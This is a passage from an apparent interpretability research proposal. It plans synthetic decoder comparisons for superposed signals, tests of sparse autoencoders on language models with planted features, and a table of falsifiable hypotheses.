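The sensitivity measure doesn't count false positives, and it leaves out rare latents and those that stop responding when their own examples are shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the largest autoencoder. Researchers could still use the measure to test whether competition silences latents, by generating snippets that contain a latent's feature together with a second, stronger one and checking whether sensitivity drops.

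### A proposed experiment with known signals

The following experiment is a proposal, and its numbers are theoretical predictions. It stores d = 1,000 signals in m = 100 channels. The closest precedent is the comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, who also counted the computation each decoder used. But their signals occurred independently, and each dataset had a fixed number of active signals, so they could not measure the effect of co-occurrence.

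The researcher samples the signals f and the matrix W, computes h = Wf, adds a little noise to h and tries to recover f with each decoder.

| Choice | Settings |
|---|---|
| Average number of active signals, k | 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 |
| Correlation within groups of ten signals | 0, 0.3 or 0.6 |
| Sensing matrix W | Dense with both signs; 10% nonzero and all positive; the same sparse matrix with random signs |
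| Strong overlaps | 50 pairs with an overlap of 0.5, half within groups and half between groups |
| Strength of an active signal | Between 0.5 and 2 |
| Random draws of each condition | 5 |

This makes 45 conditions and 225 datasets. The two sparse matrices have zeros in the same places, so a difference in their results must come from the signs. To create correlated signals, the researcher can use Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method, which draws correlated numbers from a normal distribution and activates each signal whose number exceeds a cutoff. Only the cutoff determines how often a signal is active, so the researcher can change the correlation without changing the frequency.

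Linear, ReLU, iterative, elimination and competitive decoders all receive the same data. The iterative decoder allows only nonnegative signals, and the elimination decoder solves for the strengths of the remaining candidates. The competitive decoder divides all its readouts by their overall size before applying a threshold. In the first stage, the iterative and elimination decoders receive W, while the others train on the true signal values. In the second stage, every decoder must learn from h alone.

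Equal computation matters because an iterative decoder could perform better just by using more computation. One iteration takes about 200,000 multiplications, half to predict h from the current estimate and half to correct the estimate, so twenty iterations take about 4 million. A one-pass decoder with a hidden layer of about 3,600 units takes the same number, so the comparison should include it alongside the plain linear and ReLU versions, which cannot use the extra computation.

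The researcher measures R², misses and false positives, because a linear decoder can have a very low R² and still detect nearly every signal with a threshold. To compare misses fairly, the researcher uses separate data to set each decoder's threshold so that it averages one false positive per input, then counts the signals it misses. The researcher can also fix the miss rate and compare false positives.

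#### What compressed sensing already predicts

Suppose W is dense and random, every active signal has strength 1, and each readout uses the signal's own direction with a threshold of 0.5. With two active signals, the readouts produce about one false report in every five inputs. With five active signals, they produce about 13 false reports per input, and with ten, about 57. Without noise, sparse optimization should recover up to about 24 active signals exactly, according to David Donoho and Jared Tanner's formula for random matrices and nonnegative signals. If the iterative decoder easily outperforms these readouts with ten active signals, that confirms compressed sensing but provides no evidence about the olfactory bulb.

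#### What would support or refute each hypothesis

If the hypothesis about repeated inference is right, the iterative decoder's lead should also be larger for overlapping pairs within a group than for equally overlapping pairs from different groups. The hidden-layer decoder should partly catch up on combinations that were common in training, but not on new ones. The hypothesis fails if the lead is the same for both kinds of pair, or if the hidden-layer decoder also catches up on new combinations.

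Elimination should work only with the sparse, positive matrix, because a dense matrix leaves no channel silent and negative entries let signals cancel. With the positive matrix, elimination should leave about 2 false candidates when five signals are active and about 28 when ten are. In the ten-signal case, the roughly 38 remaining candidates, true and false, are fewer than the roughly 65 active channels, so solving for their strengths should remove the false ones. This should stop working at about 13 active signals.

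However, all of that follows from arithmetic. The iterative decoder also uses silent channels, because when signals are nonnegative, a channel that reads zero rules out every signal that would have activated it. Elimination is therefore only interesting if it reaches the same accuracy with less computation. If two or three iterations of the decoder are as accurate with the same amount of computation, silent channels don't need a special mechanism.

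The competitive decoder should help most when the number of active signals varies widely between inputs, because a fixed threshold cannot suit them all. The control is a ReLU decoder that receives the total activity as an extra input. If the control does equally well, competition between individual signals adds nothing beyond what the total provides.

The crossover at 1/p, where p is the fraction of channels a signal activates alone, concerns the channels rather than the decoder, so it needs a separate comparison. In one version, each channel adds its inputs and saturates. In the other, signals compete for each channel as antagonistic odorants do, and how strongly a signal occupies a channel is independent of how strongly it activates it. If p is a tenth, the crossover should come at about ten active signals. The hypothesis fails if there is no crossover or if it comes at a very different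 number.

In the second stage, rare signals need long training. Bal trained a toy network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so no feature had to overlap with another. When each feature was active 1% of the time, about 82% of them still appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. A researcher who stops training too early could therefore mistake slow learning for a property of the code.

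### Moving to a trained language model

A synthetic test shows what a decoder can do, but not what training produces. Testing the latter requires a trained network whose features are known, and Shi and colleagues say that a full, independently justified list of such features is still missing. Board-game models come closest, because a network trained on chess moves has to keep track of the board, so many of its features are known in advance. In one study that Shi and colleagues describe, the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 for how well single latents detected board properties, compared with 0.11 for autoencoders trained on a network with random weights. Supervised linear probes scored 0.98, so the network contained the information, but the autoencoders missed much of it.

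The same study shows how a test score can be misleading. At an early layer, autoencoders seemed to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.52. Excluding pieces still on their starting squares lowered the score to 0.01, so the autoencoders had mostly been getting credit for pieces that had not moved.

Researchers could get the same control in language models by planting features. They could invent a few hundred words, give each some made-up properties that affect which words follow, and add sentences containing these words to a small model's training text. They could then set the quantities that the biological hypotheses depend on, which are how often each property occurs, which others accompany it, and how much the loss rises when the model misses it. Training would still determine the directions that represent the properties.

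Planting a feature directly in the activations, by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream, gives the researcher an exact direction to recover, unlike planting it through the training text. However, the model may have no use for the added vector. This method can test level 3, while features planted through the training text can test level 5.

Before testing a hypothesis, the researcher has to check that the model represents the planted properties. Supervised probes can do this. If a probe also fails, a poor autoencoder score may be due to the model rather than the autoencoder. The researcher should also run the probes on an untrained copy of the model, because a probe can succeed there by recognising the invented words. Testing each property in sentences with new words or word orders would reduce this problem.

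The next step is to change the features. Removing a planted feature should impair only the predictions that depend on it, and strengthening it should have the opposite effect on those predictions. Each change needs a control of the same size in a random direction, since any large enough change can disrupt a model. Each change should also be tested at several sizes, because a large one can damage unrelated abilities. If the test uses a sparse autoencoder, comparing it with the partly frozen versions from Korznikov and colleagues shows how much of its score depends on learned directions.

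Both the language model and the autoencoder need several training runs. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of one autoencoder design three times each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures, four of them based on reconstruction, could reliably distinguish differences between versions from variation between runs. On several common measures, a different version scored best in each of the three runs. Five runs each for the language model and the autoencoder would be a reasonable start, with more if the expected difference is small.

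Chanin also advises against two popular measures, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, because scores on both could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer. The most reliable alternative was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. With one latent, it can detect a difference of 0.004 between two single scores, about a ninth of the smallest difference the five-dataset version can detect. But a reliable test can still produce the same misleading result every time, so planted features should remain the main reference.

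### One test for each hypothesis

| Hypothesis | Measurement | Control | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Number of neurons with one response far above all their others, in networks that differ only in width | Planted features that are equally frequent but cost little to miss | The number does not grow with width, or costly features get no more of these neurons than cheap ones |
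| Competition | Recoverable features as the number active passes 1/p, in layers that compete and layers that add | An additive layer with ordinary normalization | No crossover near 1/p, or the control does as well |
| Repeated inference | Reduction in errors for overlapping features, split by how often they occur together | A one-pass decoder with a hidden layer and equal computation | The reduction does not depend on overlap or co-occurrence, or the control matches it |
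| Random expansion | Probe accuracy with 1 to 500 latents, for learned and random directions | The same number of active latents in both | Random directions are still falling further behind at several hundred latents |
| Gating | Effect of a competing feature on the output with the gate closed, then forced open | A change of equal size along a random direction | The feature interferes while the gate is closed, or forcing the gate open makes no difference |
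| Reader-specific interference | How well VᵀW predicts errors at each attention head, weighted by co-occurrence | The same prediction from WᵀW | WᵀW predicts the errors equally well or better |
| Timing | How often unrelated, strongly overlapping features are active at the same positions and depths | Equally frequent pairs with little overlap | Both kinds of pair coincide equally often |
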